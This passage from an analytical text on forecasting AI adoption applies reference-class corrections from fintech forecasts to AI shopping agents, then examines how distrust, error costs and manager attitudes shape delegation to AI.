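Early adoption figures are a poor guide to a product's ceiling, and borrowing p and q from older products helps only if the forecaster picks the right products. In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster instead compares the predictions made for older products with what happened, then corrects the new forecast by the usual error.

Fintech, or financial technology, is an obvious reference class for forecasts of AI adoption. In the 2010s, analysts made bold forecasts for phone payments, automated investment advice and online lending between strangers. Most of the target dates fell between 2017 and 2020, so we can now compare the forecasts with actual adoption.

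### Correcting a forecast with past errors

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, set out a procedure for correcting an expert's forecast:

1. Choose a class of similar cases.
2. Find the average outcome in that class and how widely outcomes vary.
3. Ask the expert for an estimate of the new case.
4. Judge how well estimates of this kind have predicted outcomes.
5. Move the estimate towards the class average, and move it further if such estimates are unreliable.

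Kahneman and Tversky give the example of an editor who expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type sell 4,000 on average. The editor believes he could pick the better seller of any two manuscripts 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so they convert the 80% to a scale on which 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, which gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. An editor who could do no better than guess should forecast 4,000 for every book.

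Kahneman and Tversky also correct the range around the forecast. If the correlation between an expert's predictions and the outcomes is 0.4, the range for one book should be only 8% narrower than the range for the whole class. People usually give much narrower ranges. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky cite, ranges that people were 98% sure of missed the true value more than a quarter of the time. They offered their procedure as a suggestion and had not tested it systematically.

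A new drug and a new aircraft cost very different amounts to develop, but Kahneman and Tversky point out that their overruns can be compared as percentages of budget. A forecaster can compare adoption forecasts across technologies in the same way, by dividing each outcome by its forecast. A ratio of 0.5 means that the outcome was half the forecast.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* describes how Flyvbjerg used this approach for transport projects. He and the consultancy Cowi compared the budgets and final costs of 172 road projects for the British government. Half of them went over budget by more than about 15%, and a fifth by more than 32%. A planner who has budgeted £100 million for a road would therefore need to raise the budget to £115 million for an even chance of staying within it, or to £132 million for an 80% chance.

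The planned Edinburgh tram was the first project to use the new figures. Its promoter expected Line 2 to cost about £320 million, including an allowance for optimism. Reviewers replaced that allowance with the 57% increase the government recommended for rail and got £400 million. The line that opened in 2014 followed much of the same route and cost about £776 million. Its scope was different, but the adjustment based on past projects evidently didn't allow for one that went this badly.

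Flyvbjerg's figures on demand are closer to adoption forecasts. On average, new railways carried 51% fewer passengers than planners had forecast, while new roads carried 9.5% more traffic. A forecast of 10 million trips a year would therefore be corrected down to 4.9 million if railways were the reference class, but up to nearly 11 million if roads were.

Kahneman's team estimated that it would take 18 to 30 months to finish a school curriculum. When he asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken, the expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. A reference class of only finished curricula would have left out the most common kind of failure.

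### Phone payments in shops

Around 2009, analysts began forecasting rapid growth in shop payments by near-field communication (NFC), a short-range radio link between a phone and the payment terminal. *The Data and the Hype*, a PYMNTS commentary by the payments analyst Karen Webster, describes a chart of their successive forecasts, each of which started from a much lower point than the one before. The analysts had relied on other people's forecasts of terminal and handset shipments. Few merchants had contactless terminals, and shoppers had shown little interest in using them.

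In 2013 Gartner cut its forecast of the value of NFC payments by more than 40%. According to Mobile Commerce Daily's *NFC payment volume forecast revised downward by more than 40pc*, adoption had been lower than expected in every market, and well-known services such as Google Wallet were struggling. Gartner now expected NFC to make up 5% of a $721 billion mobile payments market in 2017, or about $36 billion.

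Gartner's forecast for mobile payments as a whole was much better. Gartner predicted just over $171 billion for 2012, and the total was $163.1 billion, a miss of about 5%. Most of that money was transfers between people, not purchases in shops, so the accurate total hid a large error in the part of the market that analysts were most excited about.

Gartner (2015) forecast that half of consumers in mature markets would use a phone or wearable device for mobile payments by 2018. The forecast covered NFC services, bank wallets and retailers' own apps, such as the Starbucks app. Gartner did not say how often someone had to pay by phone to count as a user, so nobody can score the forecast properly. If the standard is weekly use in shops, it was far too high for the United States. In August 2024, six years after Gartner's date, only 14% of American shoppers had used a mobile wallet in a store in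 the previous week, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Apple Pay @11* (2025). The share was 31% a year later.

Gartner was more cautious about Apple Pay and its rivals, which it expected to have limited use because shoppers saw little value in them. That part of the forecast held up. PYMNTS's *What Apple Pay At Five Says About The Future* (2019) found that people with a suitable iPhone, buying from a shop that accepted Apple Pay, used it for 5.1% of purchases in 2015, 6.9% in 2017 and about 6% in 2019. The 2019 survey covered 1,000 people, so the fall since 2017 may be sampling error.

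Over the same four years, spending on purchases that could have gone through Apple Pay rose from about $88 billion to $768 billion. Multiplying these totals by the rate of use in each year gives roughly $4.5 billion of Apple Pay purchases in 2015 and $46 billion in 2019. An analyst could therefore have forecast the value of Apple Pay purchases in 2019 correctly and still have been wrong to expect a change in shoppers' habits.

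Webster argues that cards already worked well, so paying by phone solved no problem for most shoppers. Two other apps support this explanation. Walmart accepted its own app, Walmart Pay, in all its American stores from the start, and the app ran on about 95% of smartphones, but it handled only about 3.6% of store sales in 2019. The Starbucks app accounted for roughly 40% of the company's sales because customers could order ahead and skip the queue.

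Apple Pay's share of eligible purchases later began to rise, from 6.3% in 2022 to 7.8% in 2023, which PYMNTS called the first significant move above the 6% range in eight years. It reached 8.9% in 2024 and 10.2% in 2025. The 2025 increase is within the margin of error for a sample of 519 people, but the rise since 2019 is too large to be noise. In October 2026 PYMNTS Intelligence's *Apple Pay @12* still put the share at about one in ten. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* (2026) finds that Americans' payment habits change more gradually than payment technology does.

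The dollar estimates are less reliable than the rates of use. PYMNTS Intelligence put Apple Pay's sales in American stores at $450 billion in 2025. A year later it estimated that $2.8 trillion of store sales could go through Apple Pay, and a tenth of that is only $280 billion.

### Robo-advisers

A robo-adviser is an online service that asks customers about their goals and risk tolerance, then chooses and manages a portfolio of funds for them. Among forecasts made in 2015 and 2016 of the assets robo-advisers would manage in 2020, the highest, $8 trillion from Business Insider Intelligence, was 31 times the lowest, $255 billion from the research firm MyPrivateBanking. The consultancy A.T. Kearney expected $2.2 trillion in the United States alone.

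The outcome depends on which companies count as robo-advisers. Betterment and Wealthfront, the best-known start-ups, each managed a little over $20 billion around the end of 2020. The broker Charles Schwab had roughly $50 billion in its automated service. Vanguard's service was the largest, at $160 billion to a little over $200 billion during the year, but its customers could also talk to human advisers. Together these four managed about $300 billion, or about $100 billion without Vanguard. The data company Statista put the world total at close to $1 trillion, but that is a market estimate, not a sum of company accounts.

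The $8 trillion forecast was far too high by either measure. The lowest forecast was about right if the four American services represent the market, and too low by a factor of about four if Statista's estimate does. In 2017 Business Insider Intelligence cut its forecast for 2020 to about $1 trillion, a larger cut than Gartner's.

Assets are also a poor measure of adoption. American share prices rose by more than 80% between the end of 2015 and the end of 2020, so a robo-adviser's assets could have grown a lot without any new customers. Most of the money went to Vanguard and Schwab, which already had millions of investors, instead of to the start-ups that had inspired the forecasts. A forecaster who expected start-ups to take customers from the big firms would have been wrong about who gained, even if the forecast total was right.

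### Peer-to-peer lending

A peer-to-peer lending platform matches borrowers with lenders without a bank in between. In 2015 Morgan Stanley forecast that these platforms would lend $290 billion worldwide in 2020, with a range from $150 billion to $490 billion. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, has collected the best-known figures on actual lending.

| Year | World | China | Rest of the world |
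|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $419 billion | $358 billion | About $60 billion |
| 2018 | $304.5 billion | $215 billion | $89 billion |
| 2020 | $114 billion | About $1 billion | $113 billion |

Lending passed Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2020 in 2017, three years early. Then the Chinese market collapsed, and the world total in 2020 was 39% of the forecast, below the bottom of its range. Lending outside China nearly doubled between 2017 and 2020. Anyone who judged the forecast in 2018 would have called it about right and probably too low.

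Several Chinese platforms had turned out to be frauds. One of them, Ezubao, took about $7.6 billion from some 900,000 investors before the authorities shut it down. Regulators then kept tightening the rules, and in November 2020 they announced that no platforms were left. Forecasters' ranges rarely allow for such events. One reason, according to Kahneman and Tversky, is that experts tend to assume normal conditions, and often say that if conditions change drastically, "all bets are off".

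The Cambridge figures also cover more than peer-to-peer loans, including crowdfunding and loans that platforms made with their own money. Lending between individuals was smaller than these totals, so if Morgan Stanley meant only that, its forecast for 2020 was even further above the outcome.

### Payment systems that spread fast

Phone payments, robo-advisers and peer-to-peer lending are common examples in arguments about hype because people remember them as disappointments. A reference class chosen that way selects on the outcome, and if it contains only disappointments, the method will always recommend lowering the forecast.

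Some payment systems spread very fast. The Central Bank of Brazil launched Pix, which moves money between bank accounts within seconds, in November 2020. By the end of February 2022, 114 million people had used it, about two-thirds of Brazilian adults. India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), a similar system, began in 2016. It handled about 0.9 billion payments in the year to March 2018 and about 186 billion in the year to March 2025.

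A forecaster in 2020 who expected Pix to follow Apple Pay would have greatly underestimated its adoption. Pix had advantages that Apple Pay lacked. Brazil's central bank required large banks to offer it, people could use it for free, and it replaced transfers that were often slow or expensive. Indian shopkeepers could accept UPI with a printed code instead of a terminal, and the government withdrew most of the country's banknotes a few months after UPI launched.

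Pix and UPI show that fast adoption happens, but a reference class must include forecasts as well as outcomes. In 2016, Google and Boston Consulting Group forecast that digital payments in India would reach $500 billion by 2020. UPI alone carried about $450 billion in 2020. The comparison is rough because UPI's total includes transfers between friends, which the forecast may not have covered.

| Forecast for 2020 | Predicted | Outcome | Outcome divided by forecast |
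|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-advisers, highest forecast | $8 trillion | $0.3 trillion to $1 trillion | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| Robo-advisers, lowest forecast | $255 billion | $0.3 trillion to $1 trillion | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| Online lending, central forecast | $290 billion | $114 billion | 0.4 |
| Digital payments in India | $500 billion | About $450 billion through UPI alone | About 0.9 |

The two robo-adviser forecasts cover the same technology and year, but their ratios differ by a factor of about 30. The choice of published forecast can therefore matter more to the reference class than the choice of technology. A forecaster who uses the most-quoted forecast for each technology will probably collect the highest ones, because large numbers attract attention.

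The class has too few cases to give a reliable average. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls collecting good projects with valid data the hardest and slowest part of the method. Flyvbjerg had 172 roads, built by similar methods and recorded in similar accounts, while fintech offers a handful of products, some measured in loans, others in assets or purchases.

The fairest way to choose a reference class is by features the forecaster could have known at the time. One class might be new ways to pay, such as Apple Pay, that replace a method most people are content with. Another might be payment systems, such as Pix, that a central bank requires banks to offer. A forecaster could have put Apple Pay and Pix in separate classes before either had any users.

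### Late arrival or a low ceiling

A forecast can overshoot because adoption comes later than predicted or because it never reaches the predicted level. Forecasts for Apple Pay were wrong in both ways. The two errors look the same on the target date but need different corrections.

Apple Pay's share of American shop sales depends on how many shoppers have a suitable phone, how much of their spending is in shops that accept Apple Pay, and how often they use it when they can. PYMNTS gives the figures for 2015 and 2019.

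| | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers with a suitable iPhone | 11% | 34% |
| Retail sales at merchants with contactless terminals | 19% | 51% |
| Use when both are in place | 5.1% | 6% |
| Share of shop sales (the three multiplied together) | 0.1% | 1% |

The first two rows show a delay. People replaced their phones, shops replaced their terminals, and by 2025, 85% of merchants accepted Apple Pay. The third row looked like a ceiling. Even if every shopper had owned a suitable phone and every shop had accepted Apple Pay, it would have handled only 6% of sales at the 2019 rate of use.

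That apparent ceiling then rose, so a forecaster who took 6% as final in 2019 would have been about 40% too low by 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Apple Pay's 10-Year Journey and Its Next Decade of Decisions*, wider acceptance by merchants accounted for 58% of the growth in Apple Pay's share of retail sales between 2022 and 2024. The rest may have come from habit, which people form more easily when they can pay the same way almost everywhere. If so, the low rate of use was partly a delayed effect of poor acceptance.

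The ceiling on peer-to-peer lending in China was different because regulators lowered it to zero. Robo-advisers are an intermediate case. They kept growing after 2020, but the $8 trillion forecast was so far off that it could come true only after a very long delay.

### How far fintech resembles AI

Fintech is a weak reference class for AI in general. A worker can try a chatbot without waiting for a shop to buy a terminal or a regulator to grant a licence. Phone wallets do one job, which cards already did well, while a chatbot can help with many kinds of work, so its eventual adoption depends on far more than one habit. Firms' recent forecasts of their own AI use have also been too low.

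The resemblance to fintech is much closer for AI agents that shop. These agents find a product, fill in the delivery and payment details and place the order. They depend on the same shops, banks and card networks as phone wallets, and they compete with a checkout page that most people already know how to use. Many shoppers are also unwilling to let software spend their money.

Agents have an advantage over Apple Pay, which had to wait for shops to install terminals, because many agents can use a shop's ordinary website as a person would. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which tracks orders across the fraud-prevention company's network of merchants, reports that 80% of agents' orders went through shops' own pages in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 15% in early September. The rest used special protocols that a shop has to support. A shop's security software can still block agents if it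 misidentifies them as malicious bots.

Most of that change came from Muse, an agent that Meta introduced in September. By late November it was placing 53% of the agents' orders on Forter's network. As with Vanguard and Schwab, a company that already had a huge number of customers quickly overtook smaller rivals. Forecasts based on how start-ups grow would miss this kind of jump.

### Forecasts and results for agent shopping

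McKinsey forecast in 2025 that AI agents would handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of consumer sales worldwide by 2030. The market-research firm Juniper Research expected $8 billion in 2026, rising to $1.5 trillion by 2030. McKinsey called its figure "orchestrated" revenue, which could include purchases that an agent helped arrange but did not place. If agents placed all the purchases McKinsey counted, they would make between a third and 60% of the world's online purchases in 2030.

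The first large test ran from Black Friday, 27 November, to Cyber Monday, 30 November 2026. Ndidi Oteh, who runs the marketing arm of the consultancy Accenture, said AI agents made fewer than 1% of American purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*). The payments company Adyen put agents at under 0.5% of what it processed over the four days. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gives a far smaller share, about one order in 6,150, or 0.016%.

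These shares amount to modest sums. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) puts American online spending at $48.6 billion for the five days from Thanksgiving. One per cent of that is $486 million. One order in 6,150 would be about $8 million if agents' orders were of average size, or $18 million if they were larger than other orders by the same ratio as on Forter's network, where they averaged $218 against $98 for direct purchases. Adyen (2026) processed $49 billion over the weekend, so agents' purchases there came to less than $245 million.

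Some figures are much larger because they count any sale in which AI played a part. The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026) reports a forecast of $75.8 billion in "AI-driven" sales for the same week. That is more than Adobe's figure for all American online spending, so the forecast must include other countries and a much looser kind of AI involvement. Adobe measures visits to American shopping sites that begin with a click on a link in an AI service. These visits rose by 91% in the year to Cyber Monday 2026, and the visitors were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors, though a person still placed the order.

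Juniper's figure for 2026, $8 billion, is harder to check because it covers the whole world for a full year. Consumers worldwide spend roughly $6.5 trillion a year online, so $8 billion would be about 0.12% of that, which is within the range of the late-November shares. But on Forter's network, agents' orders rose sixteenfold between the first week of September and the end of November, so their share for the whole year must have been much lower than in late November. The $8 billion was therefore probably an overshoot, unless agents' true share of orders in late November was close to Adyen's upper limit. As late as June, an Adyen executive had described the industry as barely off zero, according to PYMNTS's *Adyen on Agentic Commerce* (2026).

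Agent orders were few but grew very fast. Forter counted 197 times as many in the five days from Thanksgiving as in the 2025 peak season. To match Juniper's forecast, purchases need to grow only 3.7-fold a year. But early growth rates usually fall, sometimes quickly. Adobe found that AI-referred visits to shopping sites grew nearly eightfold in the year to Cyber Monday 2025 but less than twofold in the following year.

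A forecaster can use the fintech reference class to adjust Juniper's $1.5 trillion forecast in two ways. They can multiply it by a typical ratio of actual to forecast value, such as the 0.4 from online lending. Or they can assume that growth will follow the forecast path but later, as the slow growth of phone payments suggests, and use Juniper's figure for an earlier year. The table assumes steady growth from $8 billion in 2026.

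| Correction | Agents' purchases in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | $1.5 trillion |
| Multiply by 0.4 | $600 billion |
| One-year delay | $405 billion |
| Two-year delay | $110 billion |
| Three-year delay | $30 billion |

When a forecast assumes such fast growth, cutting its final figure by 60% is equivalent to delaying it by only about eight months. Yet seven years after Gartner's predicted date, fewer than half of American shoppers used phone wallets weekly. Correcting the amount and correcting the date therefore produce forecasts that differ by a factor of 20, and the fintech cases support the longer delays better than the 60% cut.

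But a three-year delay already looks too pessimistic, because it would put agents' purchases in 2030 at well under 0.5% of online spending. Another sixteenfold rise like the one in autumn 2026 would take agents from one order in 6,150 to about 0.26% of orders, and one more after that would take them past 4%. Part of the autumn rise came from the launch of Muse, a one-time event, but growth would have to slow very sharply for agents to need four years to get that far.

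Supporters of agent shopping could argue that it will be an exception, as Pix was, and that a reference class can never predict an exception. Kahneman and Tversky anticipated this objection and replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptions only by wrongly labelling many other cases as exceptional. To justify a smaller correction, a forecaster needs evidence that agent shopping is different, and the spread of agents through shops' own pages is some evidence of that.

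Oteh expects agents to make around 10% of purchases by Cyber Monday 2027. Her firm advises companies on selling through AI, so it benefits from high forecasts. If the rate of one order in 6,150 is right, another 197-fold rise would bring agents' share to only 3.2%. If the true share was just under 0.5%, a twentyfold rise would bring it to about 10%. Apple Pay took eleven years to reach 10% of the purchases where shoppers could use it.

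## How lack of trust slows adoption

An AI shopping agent, unlike a phone wallet, can buy the wrong thing, so anyone who lets it buy unsupervised has to trust it. Trust here means being willing to rely on an AI system's output without checking it. A lawyer who uses a chatbot every day but looks up every case it cites does not trust it in this sense. Distrust can therefore limit what people do with AI without stopping them from adopting it.

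### When delegating a task pays

Delegating a task to AI pays only if

time saved > cost of checking + (chance of an error × cost of the error)

The errors that count here are those that get past the checks. Careful checking takes longer but lets fewer errors through.

Suppose an office manager takes 30 minutes to book a hotel room for a colleague by hand. She could instead spend two minutes asking an AI system to suggest a hotel, five minutes checking the suggestion and five minutes booking the room herself. Or she could spend two minutes telling an AI agent to choose and book the room, and not check the booking. The AI gets the hotel or the dates wrong 10% of the time, and she catches nine in ten of these errors when she checks. She counts a wrong booking as a loss of 300 minutes if the room is non-refundable, or 60 minutes if she can cancel.

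| Minutes per booking | Advice | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved before checking | 23 | 28 |
| Cost of checking | 5 | 0 |
| Expected cost of errors, non-refundable room | 3 | 30 |
| **Net gain, non-refundable room** | **15** | **−2** |
| Expected cost of errors, free cancellation | 0.6 | 6 |
| **Net gain, free cancellation** | **17.4** | **22** |

Advice is worthwhile for both refundable and non-refundable rooms, but delegation is worthwhile only if she can undo a mistake. This is why advice tends to spread before delegation. For the non-refundable room, delegation would be better than advice only if the AI's error rate fell from 10% to below about 4%.

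The manager doesn't know the true error rate, so she acts on her estimate. If she thinks the AI gets 20% of bookings wrong, advice looks slightly better even with free cancellation, by about 17 minutes to 16. She will keep checking every booking and lose nearly five minutes each time. As AI becomes more reliable, distrust based on the actual consequences of errors should fade, but distrust can persist if she still believes the error rate is higher than it is.

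### Letting agents spend money

Surveys of shoppers in 2026 show a similar gap between taking AI's advice and letting it act. Mintel, a market-research firm, found that consumers were comfortable using AI to search for and compare products but far less willing to let it buy for them. They were more open to letting it buy household goods automatically than beauty products or clothes. That fits the calculation, since buying the wrong washing-up liquid does little harm. But Mintel also notes that many people enjoy shopping, and a more reliable agent would not change that.

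More than two-thirds of American consumers told Mintel they worried about the security of payments made by agents. It is hard to know how much such worries affect behaviour. PYMNTS's *43% of Retailers Are Piloting AI Shopping Agents* reports that 45% of consumers would be comfortable letting an agent complete a purchase, while 95% had at least one concern about it, so at least 40% were both comfortable and concerned.

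People's stated comfort with letting an agent buy for them is also a weak guide to adoption, since agents made fewer than 1% of American purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Many people who would let an agent buy for them may not have had a reason to try one. Inconvenience can also be an obstacle. According to Mintel, Walmart gave up the checkout inside ChatGPT because fewer shoppers completed a purchase there, and Mintel attributes this to the checkout being less convenient than a retailer's own site.

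Half of American consumers told PYMNTS that they would trust agents more if they knew they had fraud protections. These protections reduce what an error costs the shopper, but someone else has to pay the difference. Merchants already worry about liability and chargebacks, in which a card company takes a disputed payment back from the merchant. A rule that made merchants pay for agents' mistakes would encourage shoppers to delegate, but it would also give merchants a reason to block agents.

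Professionals often can't pass liability for an error to anyone else. In *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a study by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), an architecture practice asked who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building's design. A practice that remains liable has to check the design even if the tool rarely fails. Hinton's forecast didn't account for radiologists' responsibility for a diagnosis, which has much the same effect.

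### What firms say holds them back

If distrust were the main thing slowing AI adoption, firms should name it when asked what holds them back. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) reports a telephone survey of 3,503 British businesses between January and April 2026. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the share using AI had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%.

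The largest barrier was a lack of skills or understanding, which 67% of adopters and 78% of firms planning to adopt cited. Among firms that did not use AI, 65% said there was no clear business case or proven return. A lack of skills can also lead to distrust, because a firm without them can't estimate how often an AI system is wrong or easily check its output.

Ethical concerns, which cover more than unreliable output, are a separate barrier in DSIT's spring 2025 survey. They were a significant barrier for about 18% of all firms, as 22% had them and 80% of those rated them as significant. DSIT calls them the most significant barrier because of the 80% figure. Not having identified a use for AI was a significant barrier for 44% of all firms, as 71% had not identified one and 62% of those called this significant.

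Most businesses told DSIT that concerns about trust had not stopped or delayed their use of AI. Firms that did not use AI were more likely to say they lacked trust in it, often because they had little idea how it would work in their business. Their distrust may be as much a result of not using AI as a reason for it. DSIT's interviewers spoke to the person in charge of technology, so the survey missed any AI use that staff had not told that person about.

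Distrust had a clearer effect on how firms used AI. In 2025, 84% of adopters told DSIT that staff did at least some checking of AI output, and 67% said they did significant checking. Only 2% said staff did none. Firms also reported significant barriers more often for AI agents (32%) than for text generation (18%). Agents were new and few firms understood them, so distrust was probably only part of the reason.

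The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* reports official figures for firms with at least ten employees. The share using AI rose from 12% in 2023 to 35% in 2026, but the average adopter used only 1.6 AI tools. Distrust could explain this if it limited how much firms did with AI more than whether they started, but firms may also have had only one or two uses for AI.

### How people judge AI by its mistakes

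People who have never used an AI system have to guess its error rate from whatever evidence they come across. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people make this guess as they would about a person. Someone who fails an easy sum is probably bad at mathematics, so people may infer the same about an AI system that fails one. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection.

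In one study, researchers gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, an early model. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but the problems it failed were not the ones people found hard. Participants then predicted how ChatGPT, or a randomly chosen person, would do on some of the problems. They expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that were harder for humans, although the effect was about half as strong as in their predictions for a person. Seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem lowered their expectations more than seeing it fail a hard one.

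In another experiment, 117 participants assigned each of 60 problems to either a human or an AI system, and saw after each one whether the answer was right. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI.

Many participants gave every problem to the AI. The share was 34% when the AI had a name and a chatty style, but only 15% when Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as a neutral "black box". For ten problems of each kind, the best policy would give about 14.4 right answers, the AI alone 13.2 and humans alone 10.1, so trusting the AI too much lost far fewer right answers than refusing to use it at all. Dreyfuss and Raux chose the AI's and humans' success rates to make over-adoption as likely as possible, so the experiment does not show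 which mistake is more common outside the laboratory.

Their field experiment is closer to a real adoption decision. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey, a parenting chatbot, had given a useless answer. Half of the parents saw answers that were wrong in a way a person might be, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. The other half saw answers that were just as useless but stranger, such as a recommendation for baby food in reply to the same question.

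Parents who saw the strange answers lost 75% more trust in the chatbot, Dewey, than the other group. Offered a link to either Dewey or parenting articles, 39% chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the other group. Afterwards, 1.3% used it, compared with 3.3%. That is only about 6 people against 15, so the choice of link is better evidence. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so a few odd mistakes put some parents off a good product.

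Dreyfuss and Raux's model also predicts that, as AI improves over time, people who judge it in this way will adopt it late and then use it even for tasks that humans do better. A forecaster who saw only the delay would underestimate the later jump in use.

### Managers as gatekeepers

The person who decides whether a team uses AI is often a manager who worries about more than wrong answers. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. Each manager watched one of three randomly assigned two-minute videos: evidence that AI raises productivity, evidence that it displaces workers, or, as a control, neutral facts about AI companies.

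The video about job losses reduced managers' intentions to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of those who watched it scored below the control group's average, compared with half of the control group. Viewers also planned to hire slightly less. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, probably because most managers already expected AI to help. It made managers more inclined to argue for AI if their teams made little use of it or their bosses gave it little support.

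At the start, more than 70% of these managers felt positive about AI, and around three-quarters said their teams used it at least weekly. Analysis of their answers suggests that the job-loss video's effect came about equally from making AI seem riskier and making it seem less useful.

The experiment measured managers' intentions just after a video, not what they later did. It also concerned fear of job losses rather than distrust of AI's output, and a manager could fear a tool because they trust it to be accurate. The managers came from an online panel, whose members tend to be more at ease with technology than managers in general.

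Staff can act on such fears. Merritt and colleagues cite an older study by Atkin and others of football factories in Pakistan, where workers misinformed the owners about a cost-saving technology and few factories adopted it. Forecasts based on executives' plans can overshoot for the same reason if their staff stand to lose from the change.

### Using AI without trusting it

*What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025) presents public trust as a way to speed up adoption. Some surveys suggest that people adopt AI before they trust it. ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK* reports a survey by the consultancy EY in which 43% of people trusted companies that use AI-powered services, and only 14% were comfortable with fully autonomous AI. The people who used AI most were also the most concerned about it. *AI adoption insights* (Leaver, 2026) likewise describes Australian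 businesses that are adopting AI while their trust lags behind.

Frequent users may be worried because they have seen AI make more mistakes. They can keep using it despite their doubts by checking its output or by using it only where mistakes do little harm. Stated distrust is therefore a poor predictor of whether someone will use a chatbot. It may be a better predictor of whether they will let an agent act alone, but testing this would require following the same people over time, which the surveys do not do.

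Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code, its AI agent for writing software. By default, the agent asks for approval before each action, but users can switch this off. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent work through a whole session without manual approval about 20% of the time. After roughly 750 sessions, users did so more than 40% of the time.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users have found a way to check the agent that takes less effort, but they don't fully trust it, since full trust would have meant fewer interruptions.

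In a study reposted by the Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic concludes that users give models less freedom than the models can handle. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It also concedes that some users may have adjusted the settings to suit preferences they already had. People who found the agent unreliable probably stopped long before their 750th session, which would raise the average among those who remained.

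Programmers are also unusually well placed to learn when to trust an agent. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so they see it succeed and fail many times. They can usually test code before using it and go back to an earlier version. Someone who lets an agent book one family holiday a year learns far more slowly, and may not be able to undo the booking. The rise from 20% to 40% is therefore a poor guide to how fast delegation will spread in shopping or medicine.

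### Where trust enters a diffusion model

The Bass model has no term for trust, so a forecaster has to decide which of its three parameters distrust would change. If people doubt advertisements and news reports about AI, the coefficient of innovation, p, is lower. If early adopters pass on stories of strange mistakes, the coefficient of imitation, q, is lower. If some people or firms will never rely on AI for the use being forecast, the ceiling, m, is lower.

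The table shows adoption for a hypothetical product with p = 0.03, q = 0.38 and a ceiling of 40% of firms, and then with each value halved in turn.

| Effect of distrust | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 33% | 40% |
| Halves p | 8% | 26% | 40% |
| Halves q | 9% | 21% | 37% |
| Halves the ceiling | 7% | 16% | 20% |

After five years, adoption is between 7% and 9% of firms under all three kinds of distrust. After 20 years, a lower p has made almost no difference, while a lower ceiling has cut adoption in half. A forecaster who knows that people distrust a product therefore can't tell from slow early adoption whether the distrust will delay adoption or reduce its final level.

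Parents in the Dewey experiment saw other people's failed conversations, which is close to the word of mouth that q represents. The stranger mistakes reduced the share choosing the chatbot by about a fifth. If they also reduced q by a fifth, to about 0.30, adoption after ten years would be 28% instead of 33%. This is only a rough estimate, because every parent in the experiment saw mistakes rather than a typical mix of good and bad answers.

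The job-loss video was an outside influence, so its effect on managers belongs mainly in p. But a manager who permanently refuses to let a team use AI lowers the ceiling for that team. A legal duty to check every output also lowers the ceiling, if the ceiling refers to delegation rather than any use at all. These ceilings can rise when the law changes or when someone offers to insure against errors.

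*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) proposes a model in which reliability helps set the ceiling on adoption. The model calculates the net benefit of using AI for each task from the value of success, the loss from failure, the user's time and the effort of switching between programs. The ceiling is the share of all tasks, weighted by how often they arise, with a positive net benefit. Making AI more reliable or its mistakes less harmful therefore raises the ceiling.

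Use at time t is the sum of a novelty effect that fades and a practical benefit that grows:

A(t) = N₀e^(−αt) + U(1 − e^(−βt))

Here N₀ is the initial use out of curiosity, α is how fast it fades, U is the ceiling and β is how fast people take up the tool for its practical value. Suppose N₀ is 20% of tasks, U is 30%, and α and β are 0.5 and 0.1 a month. Use falls from 20% to about 12% in the third month, then climbs towards 30%. A forecaster who saw only the first three months might conclude that people had tried AI and rejected it. If better integration into other software doubled β to 0.2, use would fall only to about 17%.

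In the model, a user should prefer a less reliable agent to a chatbot when the time the agent saves is worth more than the losses from its extra failures. In the hotel example, delegating to the agent is better than taking the chatbot's advice only when an error loses the user less than about 111 minutes. Alpay and Alpay state that agents are favoured when losses from failure vary widely and a few are very large. That holds only if the agent is more reliable but takes more of the user's time. Large losses count against an agent that is faster but less reliable.

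In their abstract, Alpay and Alpay describe their analyses as synthetic, but they later present results for 850 users as field data. Their figures are therefore not evidence about real adoption. Their model still illustrates how a forecaster could estimate an adoption ceiling from error rates and the cost of errors, without waiting for the S-curve to flatten. Firms could measure both for a task such as answering customers' emails, and repeat the estimate whenever a better AI model came out.

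## How complementary investment delays results, and whether AI shortens the delay

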